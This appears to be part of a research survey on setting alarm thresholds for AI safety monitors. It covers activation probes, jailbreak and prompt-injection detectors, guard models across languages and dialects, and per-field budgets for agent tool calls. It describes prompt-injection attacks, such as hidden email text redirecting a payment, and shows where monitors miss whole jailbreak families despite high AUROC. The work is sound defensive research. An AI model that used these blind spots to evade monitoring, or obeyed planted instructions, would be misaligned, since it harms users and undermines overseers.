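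Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, so the share of sessions with a false alarm must be lower.

Other reports count sessions or tasks but give the share of alarms that were false, not the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless tasks that raised an alarm. In the company deployment described in *ADR* (2026), analysts judged 49% of flagged sessions to be false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of several monitors' alarms were for safe tasks.

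### From steps to tasks

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps. A harmless ten-step task avoids a false alarm only if all ten steps do. If the steps are independent, this happens with probability 0.95^10, or 59.9%, so the false alarm rate per task is 40.1%. For n steps with a false alarm rate of p each, the formula is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 5% per step, it gives 22.6% for five steps and 64.2% for twenty.

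Steps in the same task are seldom independent, because they involve the same instructions and files. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits that hold for any kind of dependence:

p ≤ false alarm rate per task ≤ min(1, np).

If each of a task's ten steps has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% when the alarms all fall in the same tasks, so that 5% of tasks have ten false alarms each and the rest have none. It is 50% when no task has more than one. More data on single steps cannot narrow this range unless the operator also knows which steps belong to the same task.

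An operator could rely on the upper limit and allow each of ten steps a false alarm rate of 0.5%, which keeps the rate per task at or below 5%. That is stricter than necessary if alarms tend to cluster in a few tasks. A better solution is to calibrate on the highest step score in each task, as Schirmer and colleagues in effect did for conversations.

### How many harmless tasks a threshold needs

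An operator who sets a threshold once and keeps it needs the high-probability guarantee. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) shows how to find the more cautious rank this guarantee requires.

Suppose the operator has m independent harmless tasks and uses the r-th highest of their scores as the threshold. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless tasks would exceed. The threshold's true false alarm rate is above α only if the threshold is below t, which means that fewer than r of the m calibration tasks scored above t. Each task does so with probability α, so the binomial distribution gives

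P(true rate > α) = Σ C(m, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(m−j), summed from j = 0 to r − 1,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks from m. The operator picks the largest r for which this probability is at most δ.

The most cautious choice is r = 1, the highest calibration score. It fails only if none of the m tasks scored above t, which has probability (1 − α)^m. If even this is more than δ, no rank is cautious enough. The minimum number of tasks is therefore

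m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The table compares this minimum, at 95% confidence (δ = 5%), with the smaller one for the average guarantee.

| False alarm budget | Harmless tasks needed, average guarantee | Harmless tasks needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Nuclear engineers use the same rule and call it Wilks' formula. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the same sample sizes, 59 and 299 measurements, for 95% confidence.

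A calibration set of the minimum size makes the detector very conservative. With 59 tasks, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and a new harmless task scores above it only one time in 60 on average, about a third of the 5% allowed.

### Why steps from one task don't count separately

Six tasks with ten steps each provide 60 scores, but six tasks are too few to meet a 5% budget for false alarms per task. The highest of the 60 scores is also the highest of the six task scores, and a seventh task from the same source has a one in seven chance of exceeding it. With the threshold set at that score, the false alarm rate per task would average 14%. If all the calibration steps came from a single task, the rate would average 50%, however many steps there were.

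Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, describe the same problem using test scores of pupils from several classrooms. Pupils in one classroom tend to resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable with pupils from a new one. Their method gives each classroom the same total weight, however many pupils it has. It needs at least 1/α − 1 classrooms for a useful result, the same minimum as for the average guarantee but counted in classrooms instead of cases. The method predicts for one pupil in a new classroom, which corresponds to one step of a new task, so an operator who counts alarms by task still has to calibrate on each task's highest score.

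### Four tests of activation monitors

Gao used four settings to test detectors that read a model's internal activations. In this audit, a unit is "harmless" if the event the detector is meant to predict did not happen, even if that event is only a refusal or a failed task.

| Setting | What the detector predicts | Alarm unit | Harmless calibration units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a text describes a situation that could lead to significant harm | One text | 69 |
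| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out instructions planted by an attacker | Ten attempts at one case | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail at its task | One task template, with all its variants | 23 |

For each setting, Gao compared a detector based on text, one based on activations and one based on both. A model computes its activations from the text, so they add no information to it, but they may make the information easier for a small detector to use.

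Researchers usually summarise such detectors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. The next table shows the AUROC of the combined detector and its results with thresholds calibrated at 95% confidence.

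| Setting | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms | 5% budget: detected | 10% budget: false alarms | 10% budget: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 0.0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Adding activations helped in the first two settings. At the 5% budget, the text detector alone caught 38% of high-stakes texts and 61% of refusals, while the combined detector caught 64% and 72%. The very low false alarm rates on Models Under Pressure probably reflect its small calibration set. With 69 harmless texts, the 5% threshold had to be the highest score among them.

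Of the 969 LASR requests, 207 appeared in both the training and the test data. On the other 762, which Gao kept as unseen, the combined detector still caught 71% and 77% of refusals at the two budgets, so the overlap explains little of its success.

#### High AUROC, no detections

In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads while doing a job for a user. Gao had an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B attempt each case ten times. The detector scored each attempt after the agent read the hidden instructions and before its next action. A case counted as a false alarm if its highest-scoring safe attempt triggered the detector, and as a detection if its highest-scoring unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

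One detector, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting.

This is possible because AUROC depends on every pair of harmless and unsafe cases, whereas a threshold for a low false alarm rate depends only on the highest harmless scores. If 8% of harmless cases scored above every unsafe case and the other 92% scored below them all, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would catch no unsafe cases. In the experiment, the threshold was the second highest of 100 calibration scores, so two harmless cases with unusually high scores were enough to make it too high for the unsafe cases to reach.

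The contrast is also partly due to different units. The AUROC of 0.922 is calculated over single attempts, while the 38 are cases, so Gao leaves this detector out of the paper's chart. The main activation detector, which used only the last position in the request, had an AUROC of 0.80 by case and caught two of the 38 at the 5% setting.

AUROC and detection at a fixed false alarm budget can move in opposite directions. When Gao retrained the LASR activation detector to focus on low false alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals caught at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% budget cut detection from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results, so the successful attempt shows only that this can happen.

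#### Budgets exceeded in testing

At the 10% budget, the main AgentDojo detectors raised too many alarms. The activation detector flagged 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%), and the text and combined detectors flagged 15 (20.0%). The threshold was the fifth highest of 100 calibration scores, which should have produced about four false alarms. Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets had different user tasks, and the detectors' scores apparently were not comparable between them.

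The average also hid differences between kinds of task. At the 5% budget, the text detector raised two false alarms, both in tasks involving the workplace chat program Slack. Its false alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

#### When no threshold can be certified

The ST-WebAgentBench test produced 2,237 scored steps, but the calibration set had only 23 independent harmless task templates, and a 10% budget requires 29. Gao therefore reported that no threshold could be certified, instead of listing a false alarm rate of 0% for a detector that never raises an alarm.

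With 23 units, the highest calibration score does support a weaker claim, that the false alarm rate is at most 12.2% at 95% confidence, or at most 10% at 91% confidence. An operator could reasonably choose either target, but would still need test data to learn how many failures the detector catches.

### Three levels of claim

Gao distinguishes three claims that researchers can make about an activation monitor, each needing more evidence than the one before:

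1. Representation accessibility means that a detector can rank new cases by reading the activations.
2. Restricted predictive value means that activations also improve on a capable detector that has access to the same text at the same moment.
3. Alarm-policy validity means that the alarm works at a fixed threshold. The researcher must define the alarm unit and calibrate on independent data, and the detector must then stay within its budget and catch enough unsafe cases in a sufficiently large test.

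Models Under Pressure and LASR reached the second level. AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench reached only the first, because activations gave no clear improvement over text. No setting reached the third, which required, among other things, catching at least 80% of events at both budgets. Gao chose that figure for the project and does not present it as a general standard. Some operators would use a detector that caught 72% of events with 2.4% false alarms.

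The AgentDojo results depend heavily on treating ten attempts as one unit. Gao describes this grouping as a stress test for systems that may retry a task, and it does not estimate the error rates of an agent that runs once. With only the first attempt, the text detector caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 over ten attempts. When Gao analysed each of the ten attempts separately, only four had enough harmless calibration cases to set a 5% threshold. At the 10% budget, the text detector caught between 5% and 94% of unsafe cases, depending on the attempt.

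The test also had only 38 unsafe cases, short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. The shortfall hardly affects the most striking result, because zero detections in 38 independent cases would make a true detection rate above about 9% implausible. A greater limitation is that the AgentDojo test covered one small model and one kind of attack.

### Thresholds that held per task

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, show that a budget per task can hold when there are enough independent tasks. They monitored an agent that operates desktop software for failed tasks instead of misuse. The agent completed 290 of 361 tasks, taking 6,883 actions in total. A successful task with one or more alarms counted as one false alarm, however many actions it involved.

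The monitor counts warning signs, such as phrases like "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning, and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set this threshold using successful tasks, at 95% confidence, with a procedure that can return no threshold. They split the 290 successes into separate sets for fitting, calibration and testing, and repeated this 200 times.

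| False alarm budget per task | Average false alarm rate | Failures detected | Splits that exceeded the budget in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 24% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 41% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 56% | 6.5% |

The last column is close to the 5% of failures that the guarantee allows. Detection was modest and varied by type of task. With the 10% budget, the monitor caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several programs but none in document editing, where failed runs tended to end quickly and without visible trouble.

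*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also counts false alarms per successful run, but with the average guarantee. At a 10% false-alarm budget, its monitor caught 56% to 93% of failed runs across four benchmarks.

Kumar and colleagues then replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one, keeping the same threshold, monitor and alarm unit. The false alarm rate tripled. They conclude that an operator must recalibrate on successful tasks from each new configuration.

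## Thresholds set on curated prompts and used on real users

A change of users can invalidate a threshold even when the model, the detector and the alarm unit stay the same. Developers often calibrate on curated prompts, which are tidy instructions collected for training or testing, and then run the detector on real users' prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects false alarms, then corrected the thresholds and counted how many attacks the detectors still caught.

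Four of their five detectors use a language model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. A linear probe learns to separate the same two groups. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which describe how training on it would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for internal activity associated with refusals. The fifth, a baseline, uses only perplexity, a measure of how improbable a prompt's wording is.

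Each detector ran on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of the 20 detector-model pairs, Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, scored above it. They then applied that threshold to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, both collections of real users' prompts to chatbots. The table shows the share of harmless ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged.

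| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's nominal 5% false-positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%. On Dolly prompts held back from calibration, its rate on Llama 2 stayed close to 5%, so a developer who tested only on more curated prompts would have missed the increase. The results on WildChat were similar, with 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs exceeding 5%, one of them by only 0.2 points. The exception, HiddenDetect on Mistral, flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts but caught less than 4% of attacks.

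Under the limit given earlier for shifts in harmless traffic, a rise from 5% to 27.2% means that the total variation distance between curated and real prompts is at least about 22 percentage points. Similarity weights like Schmitt's could correct for this difference only if enough of the 200 curated prompts resembled real traffic.

### Chance, sample size and other explanations

A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, so its false alarm rate would differ somewhat from 5% even if real users wrote exactly like Dolly's contributors. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that if curated and real prompts were exchangeable, the measured rate would exceed about 9% only one time in twenty.

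Two kinds of chance variation account for a limit of this size. When ten of 200 calibration scores lie above the threshold, its actual false alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, by the Beta distribution described earlier. Measuring that rate on 500 test prompts adds an error of about 1 point. Together they give a standard deviation of about 1.9 points around an average of 5.5%, and the top 5% of that distribution starts near 9%. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 pairs are above 9%. Most of the excesses remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

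The Dolly set's small size could still have contributed to the extra false alarms, because the ToxicChat set that Tehabsim and colleagues used for comparison had about 1,000 prompts. To test this, they recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples no larger than the Dolly set. The resulting thresholds still produced fewer false alarms on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did, so the source of the prompts matters more than their number.

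Part of the problem is specific to MTK and the linear probe, which took 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts from Dolly, the same dataset that supplied prompts for setting the threshold. No prompt was used for both purposes, but the new Dolly prompts still received unusually low scores, which lowered the threshold. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the perplexity baseline has no reference prompts and still flagged 12% to 17% of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

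Some WildChat alarms may be correct, since the automatic process that labelled those prompts harmless may have missed some harmful ones. But removing the prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak attempt barely changed the results. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts worked better on the other than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not perfectly.

Other kinds of detector have the same weakness. *SpecGuard* (2026) tests a detector of backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt activates. The detector scores clean prompts differently on structured tasks, such as mathematics, than on open-ended ones, such as summarising news. Even on summaries, the hardest case, the detector ranks triggered prompts above clean ones fairly well (AUROC 0.874), but a threshold calibrated on one kind of task can be badly wrong for another. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a judge that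 looks for attacks hidden in documents flagged 18.9% of harmless items overall but 91.1% of harmless emails when given one set of instructions.

### What recalibration did to detection

When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on real ToxicChat prompts, its false alarm rate returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average detection rate across twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The earlier, higher detection rates had depended on flagging far more harmless prompts than the false alarm limit allowed.

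A family here is a set of attack prompts from one published method or collection. The next table shows the share of prompts that MTK detected in five of the families after recalibration.

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
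| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

As in Gao's tests, a high AUROC did not guarantee detection. The AUROC is at least 0.85 for every family and model in these five rows, including those where MTK missed almost everything. For SAA on Llama 2 it is 0.942, which means that an SAA prompt outscores 94.2% of harmless prompts on average. That is just short of the roughly 95% a prompt must outscore to trigger an alarm at a 5% budget.

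A small change in the threshold can have a large effect on detection. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the threshold on Llama 2, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100%, while the false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. That is 11 more false alarms in a test set of 500 harmless prompts. Nearly all the SAA prompts had scores in the narrow band between the two thresholds.

When scores are this tightly bunched, random variation in the calibration sample can determine whether a detector catches a family. If a threshold is set for a 5% false alarm rate on 1,000 prompts, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The high-probability guarantee would make SAA harder to detect, because at 95% confidence it lowers the average false alarm rate to about 3.9%. A budget of 8% would not be a general remedy either, because the miss on Llama 3 did not depend on such small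 changes in the threshold, and an operator cannot know in advance where the next family's scores will fall.

The released SAA prompts all share one underlying request, which could have made their scores unusually similar. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 prompts with different requests. MTK detected 11.2% of these on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, almost the same rates as on the released prompts.

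The problem extended beyond SAA and MTK. Of the 16 pairs that combine an internal detector with a model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. Nine pairs still did when SAA was excluded. At a 1% false alarm budget, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% detection across the twelve families. At the same budget, the simple perplexity baseline caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models but missed most of the other attacks. Using it alongside an internal detector could catch some attacks that the internal detector misses, but the two would have to share one false alarm budget.

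#### Adding examples of a missed attack

An operator who discovers such a gap might add examples of the missed family to the detector's reference prompts. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA examples that were not in the test set, then recalibrated. The figures below are averages over three sets of reference prompts.

| Model | SAA detected: before | SAA detected: after | Other families: before | Other families: after |
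|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On three models, the new SAA examples greatly improved SAA detection but made other results modestly worse. On Mistral, they reduced detection of everything, including SAA. Replacing the same reference prompts with ordinary malicious ones left SAA detection almost unchanged on Llama 3 and Vicuna, so the improvement on those two models came from the SAA examples.

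Mistral starts at 43.8% in this table, not the 100% shown earlier, because its result depends heavily on which reference prompts MTK uses. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the reference prompts at random and kept the test prompts fixed, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Of the roughly 50 random seeds they ran MTK with, the one in the published configuration had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama 2, so results from that configuration alone are probably optimistic.

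*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports an even worse trade-off for ProtectAI-v2, a prompt-injection classifier. On two sets of attacks embedded in documents, the harmless documents scored so high that keeping false alarms at 1% pushed the threshold to the maximum score of 1.0. The classifier then missed 98.3% of the attacks in one set and 99.3% in the other. Recalibration showed that the detector could not reliably tell these attacks from harmless documents, which an operator would otherwise have learned from many false alarms.

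### Languages

In multilingual services, a threshold that suits the largest group of users may fail for the others. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. Their test cases include harmless statements that deliberately resemble hate speech, as when someone quotes an insult to condemn it, and hateful statements without slurs or swear words. All three have ties to a company that develops detection systems, but the test cases are public and they tested none of its products.

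The table gives results for two guard models in four of the languages. The Hindi cases are in the Latin alphabet, which many people use to write Hindi online.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
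| Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The false alarm rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic, which contains few such look-alikes. Both models were also built to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so the comparison between languages is more informative than the rates themselves. Qwen3Guard's false alarm rates differ by 11.2 points between its best and worst languages, about what chance alone would produce in a test of this size. Its miss rates differ by 68.6 points, while chance alone would produce a difference of 23.5. Hindi has the lowest false alarm rate, so someone who saw only those rates would conclude that the model treats Hindi speakers best.

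In the same study, a toxicity classifier with one threshold for all languages missed more hateful statements in some languages and raised more false alarms in others. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the standard threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of hateful statements in French and 25% in Portuguese, and it flagged 42% of harmless statements in French and 58% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could even out the false alarms, but they would not make the classifier useful, because its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language, not far above guessing. Nor would they make either guard model useful in Arabic and Hindi, where the AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.59, compared with an average of 0.81 in the other nine languages.

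Other detectors fail mainly through false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the smaller version of its guard model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts in English, 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indian and Nepali ones. It missed harmful prompts no more often in these groups than in English. The English figure comes from different test sets, which may explain some of the difference but hardly a fifteenfold one. An early version was trained on translated harmful prompts without matching harmless ones, so it learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a warning sign and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Adding harmless translations reduced the problem but did not solve it.

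*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in ten African languages, using prompts about local situations that native speakers had checked. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while other guard models mostly flagged harmless prompts. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 score, which reflects both kinds of error, of about 53% or less. Guessing would score about 50%, because half the test prompts are harmful. An operator therefore cannot assume that a detector will be too strict, or too lenient, in a language it handles badly.

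### Dialects

Researchers documented unequal error rates between dialects long before guard models existed. Sabadin and colleagues describe two studies from 2019. Maarten Sap and co-authors found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Thomas Davidson and co-authors found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

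Sap's group also found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its probable dialect. If annotators wrongly mark harmless posts in a dialect as offensive, those posts drop out of the harmless calibration set, and the threshold is set without them. When the detector later flags similar posts, the audit counts the alarms as correct. The measured false alarm rate can therefore be equal across dialects even when the true rate differs.

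In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters for image generators with the same prompts in standard American English and five other varieties of English. The open-source filter NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed in Indian English and fell to 8.0% in Jamaican English.

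Kim and colleagues tested whether the filter was just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until the altered prompts differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, by a numerical measure of meaning. The typos changed the false alarm rate by less than half a point, so the filter was responding to features of particular dialects.

OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite error. It flagged only about 0.2% of harmless prompts in any variety, so an audit of false alarms alone would have missed the problem. Its detection of harmful prompts fell from 30.0% in standard English to 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English, from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic.

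A language model wrote all the dialect prompts and no native speakers checked them, so the figures may reflect an exaggerated version of each dialect. When Kim and colleagues retrained a filter like NSFW-T on standard English alone, its false alarm rates in the dialects differed from its rate in standard English by 11.5 points on average. Including 2.5% of dialect prompts in the training data reduced this difference to 0.2 points, but real speakers might benefit less because the test prompts came from the same language model as the training prompts.

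### How far this applies to current systems

The models in Tehabsim's study date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading systems, but some of its findings do not depend on the model. Any detector's false alarm rate rises if real users' harmless prompts score higher than the calibration prompts, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss a family of misuse prompts.

A company with its own users can calibrate on their traffic from the start, so it would face a gap like the one between Dolly and ToxicChat mainly when it launches a new product or enters a new market. Better models also make fewer errors. Azime and colleagues found much lower rates of both false alarms and misses in leading commercial models than in guard models, and in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests, translation shifted the strongest commercial guards by about one point at most. *Improving Methodologies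 for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) examined models' own safeguards instead of separate detectors and found only slightly weaker protection in other languages than in English.

These gains aren't equal across languages. The average AUROC in Sabadin's nine better-served languages rose from 0.65 with the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the 8-billion-parameter version. AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the commercial models that Azime and colleagues tested, still scored about 15 points lower in African languages than in English.

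Tehabsim's detection rates could understate the protection users get, because a missed attack prompt does no harm if the model refuses it or gives a useless answer. In a manual check of 40 replies that an automatic judge had labeled harmful, only three contained harm that someone could act on. The rates could also overstate the protection, because the attackers in the study used published prompts and did not adapt to the detector as determined attackers would.

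False alarms also persist in frontier systems, partly by choice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, so its classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests. They cause fewer false alarms than Claude Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

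## Separate error budgets for different kinds of content

An operator can also set thresholds by kind of content. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to pay an invoice. The agent reads the amount from an email, but hidden text in the email redirects the payment to an attacker's account. The agent pays by sending a tool call, an instruction to another program, with separate fields for the amount and the account. An email may supply the amount or influence the body of a reply, but it should never determine the account. Rahman and colleagues therefore sort fields by role, such as recipient (which includes payment accounts), credential, command and message content, and give each role its own threshold and error budget. Statisticians call this Mondrian calibration.

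Their error rate for a role is the number of its fields that an attacker alters and the system lets through, divided by the total number of its fields, attacked or not.

### How an average hides a rare group

Suppose group g makes up a share p_g of all cases and has an error rate of V_g. The overall error rate is the sum of p_g × V_g over all groups. No term in the sum is negative, so if the overall rate is at most α, each term is at most α too, and

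V_g ≤ α / p_g.

If all the errors fall in one group, that group's error rate can be as high as the overall budget divided by the group's share of cases. Recipients made up about 12% of fields in the study, so an overall budget of 1% allows an error rate of up to 1% / 0.12, or about 8%, among recipients. Their share ranged from 6% to 21% depending on the model that ran the agent, so the limit ranges from about 17% down to about 5%. A 1% overall budget sets no limit for a group that makes up less than 1% of cases.

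An operator could still protect recipients by tightening the overall budget to 1% × 0.12, or 0.12%. Rahman and colleagues prove that no looser overall budget is enough if the system records only how many fields an attacker altered in each call, and not which ones. Two streams of calls can have the same scores and the same number of altered fields, even if the attacker always alters the message body in one and the recipient in the other. The system cannot tell the streams apart, so it sets the same threshold for both. To keep errors among recipients at 1% in the second stream, it must also hold the overall rate to 0.12% in the first, where the attacker never alters the recipient.

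Barber and colleagues found the same multiplication unavoidable for groups that nobody names in advance. Here the groups are named, so the operator can avoid it by giving each group its own budget. This saves little data, because a 0.12% overall budget needs at least 833 calibration fields, about 100 of them recipients, and a separate 1% budget for recipients still needs 99 recipient fields. But it blocks less content, because the strict threshold no longer applies to every message body.

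### The formula for one group and its floor

The system allows a field if its score, which estimates the influence of untrusted text, is at or below a threshold τ. For a group with n_g calibration fields, let k_g(τ) be the number that an attacker altered and that τ would allow. The rule picks the largest τ for which

(k_g(τ) + 1) / (n_g + 1) ≤ α_g.

The conformal risk control formula applies here to one group, the recipient fields. With 199 of them and a 2% budget, the threshold may let through at most three altered fields, because (3 + 1)/200 = 2%.

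Since k_g cannot be less than zero, no budget below 1/(n_g + 1) is possible. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, show that this floor applies beyond this formula. Suppose a rule has seen n cases from a group, none of them harmful, and would now let some harmful item through. If n clean cases and that item are put in random order, the item comes last with probability 1/(n + 1), and the rule then lets it through. The error rate is therefore at least 1/(n + 1). Under a smaller budget, a rule that has seen only clean cases must block everything in the group. The proof covers every deterministic rule that uses only the group's own cases, but not methods that borrow data from other groups.

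Small groups also lose part of their budget to rounding. With 150 cases and a 1% budget, the formula allows no errors in calibration, and the resulting error rate is at most 1/151, or 0.66%.

An operator who wants high confidence that every group is within budget at once needs still more data, because each group adds a chance of failure. With a Bonferroni correction, a 1% budget at 95% confidence requires at least 528 cases in each of ten groups, compared with 299 for a single group.

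### Pooling groups that are too small

The calibration sets held between 145 and 531 recipient fields per model, enough for a 1% budget on average. Credential fields, such as passwords, were much rarer, with between 0 and 22 per calibration set across 20 random splits of the data for each of six models. Even with 22 fields, the lowest possible budget is 1/23, or 4.3%. The lowest possible budget averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, which had no credential fields in some splits.

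Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate one threshold for credentials, recipients and commands together. This pool is large enough for a 1% budget on every model, and no altered credential got through in testing. But the dilution result also applies within the pool. For GPT-4o, the pool's floor of 0.20% implies about 500 calibration fields, of which at most 22 (4.4%) were credentials, so a 1% budget for the pool guarantees only that the error rate among credentials stays below about 23%. For Llama 3.3 70B, with at most six credentials among about 370 fields, the limit is about 60%.

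Finding no errors in the test adds little evidence, because the six models together produced only about 91 credential fields. At 95% confidence, 91 independent cases without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 3%. The paper therefore describes credentials as empirically controlled, not certified. An operator who needs a firm limit on a group this small could block it entirely or send every case to a human reviewer.

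Pooling can also follow a hierarchy. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, let a model answer a question only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. They calibrate thresholds for narrow groups, such as difficult questions in one subject, and for the broader groups that contain them. If a narrow group has too little data, the broader group's threshold applies. When the mix of questions shifted, a single threshold for all questions exceeded the 10% error budget in up to 47% of trials. On a set of science questions, the hierarchy eliminated violations for two of three models, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Without grouping by difficulty, violations occurred in about 11% of trials, so the benefit depended on grouping questions by a feature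 that affected the error rate.

### What separate budgets did for tool calls

Rahman and colleagues tested their method on recorded runs from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. Dilution was clearest on InjecAgent. With a 10% overall budget and GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, the system let through every altered recipient, even though its error rate over all fields was only 2.9%. When recipients had a separate budget, it let none through.

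On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 10% overall error budget let through altered values in 10.5% of recipient fields, while separate budgets let through none. This comparison favors separate budgets because their limit for recipients was 1%, ten times stricter. In a fairer test, every method had the same 1% target for recipients. Four ways of weighting errors under a single threshold each missed that target on at least one model, with error rates of up to 21.2%. Separate thresholds kept the error rate at or below 0.3%.

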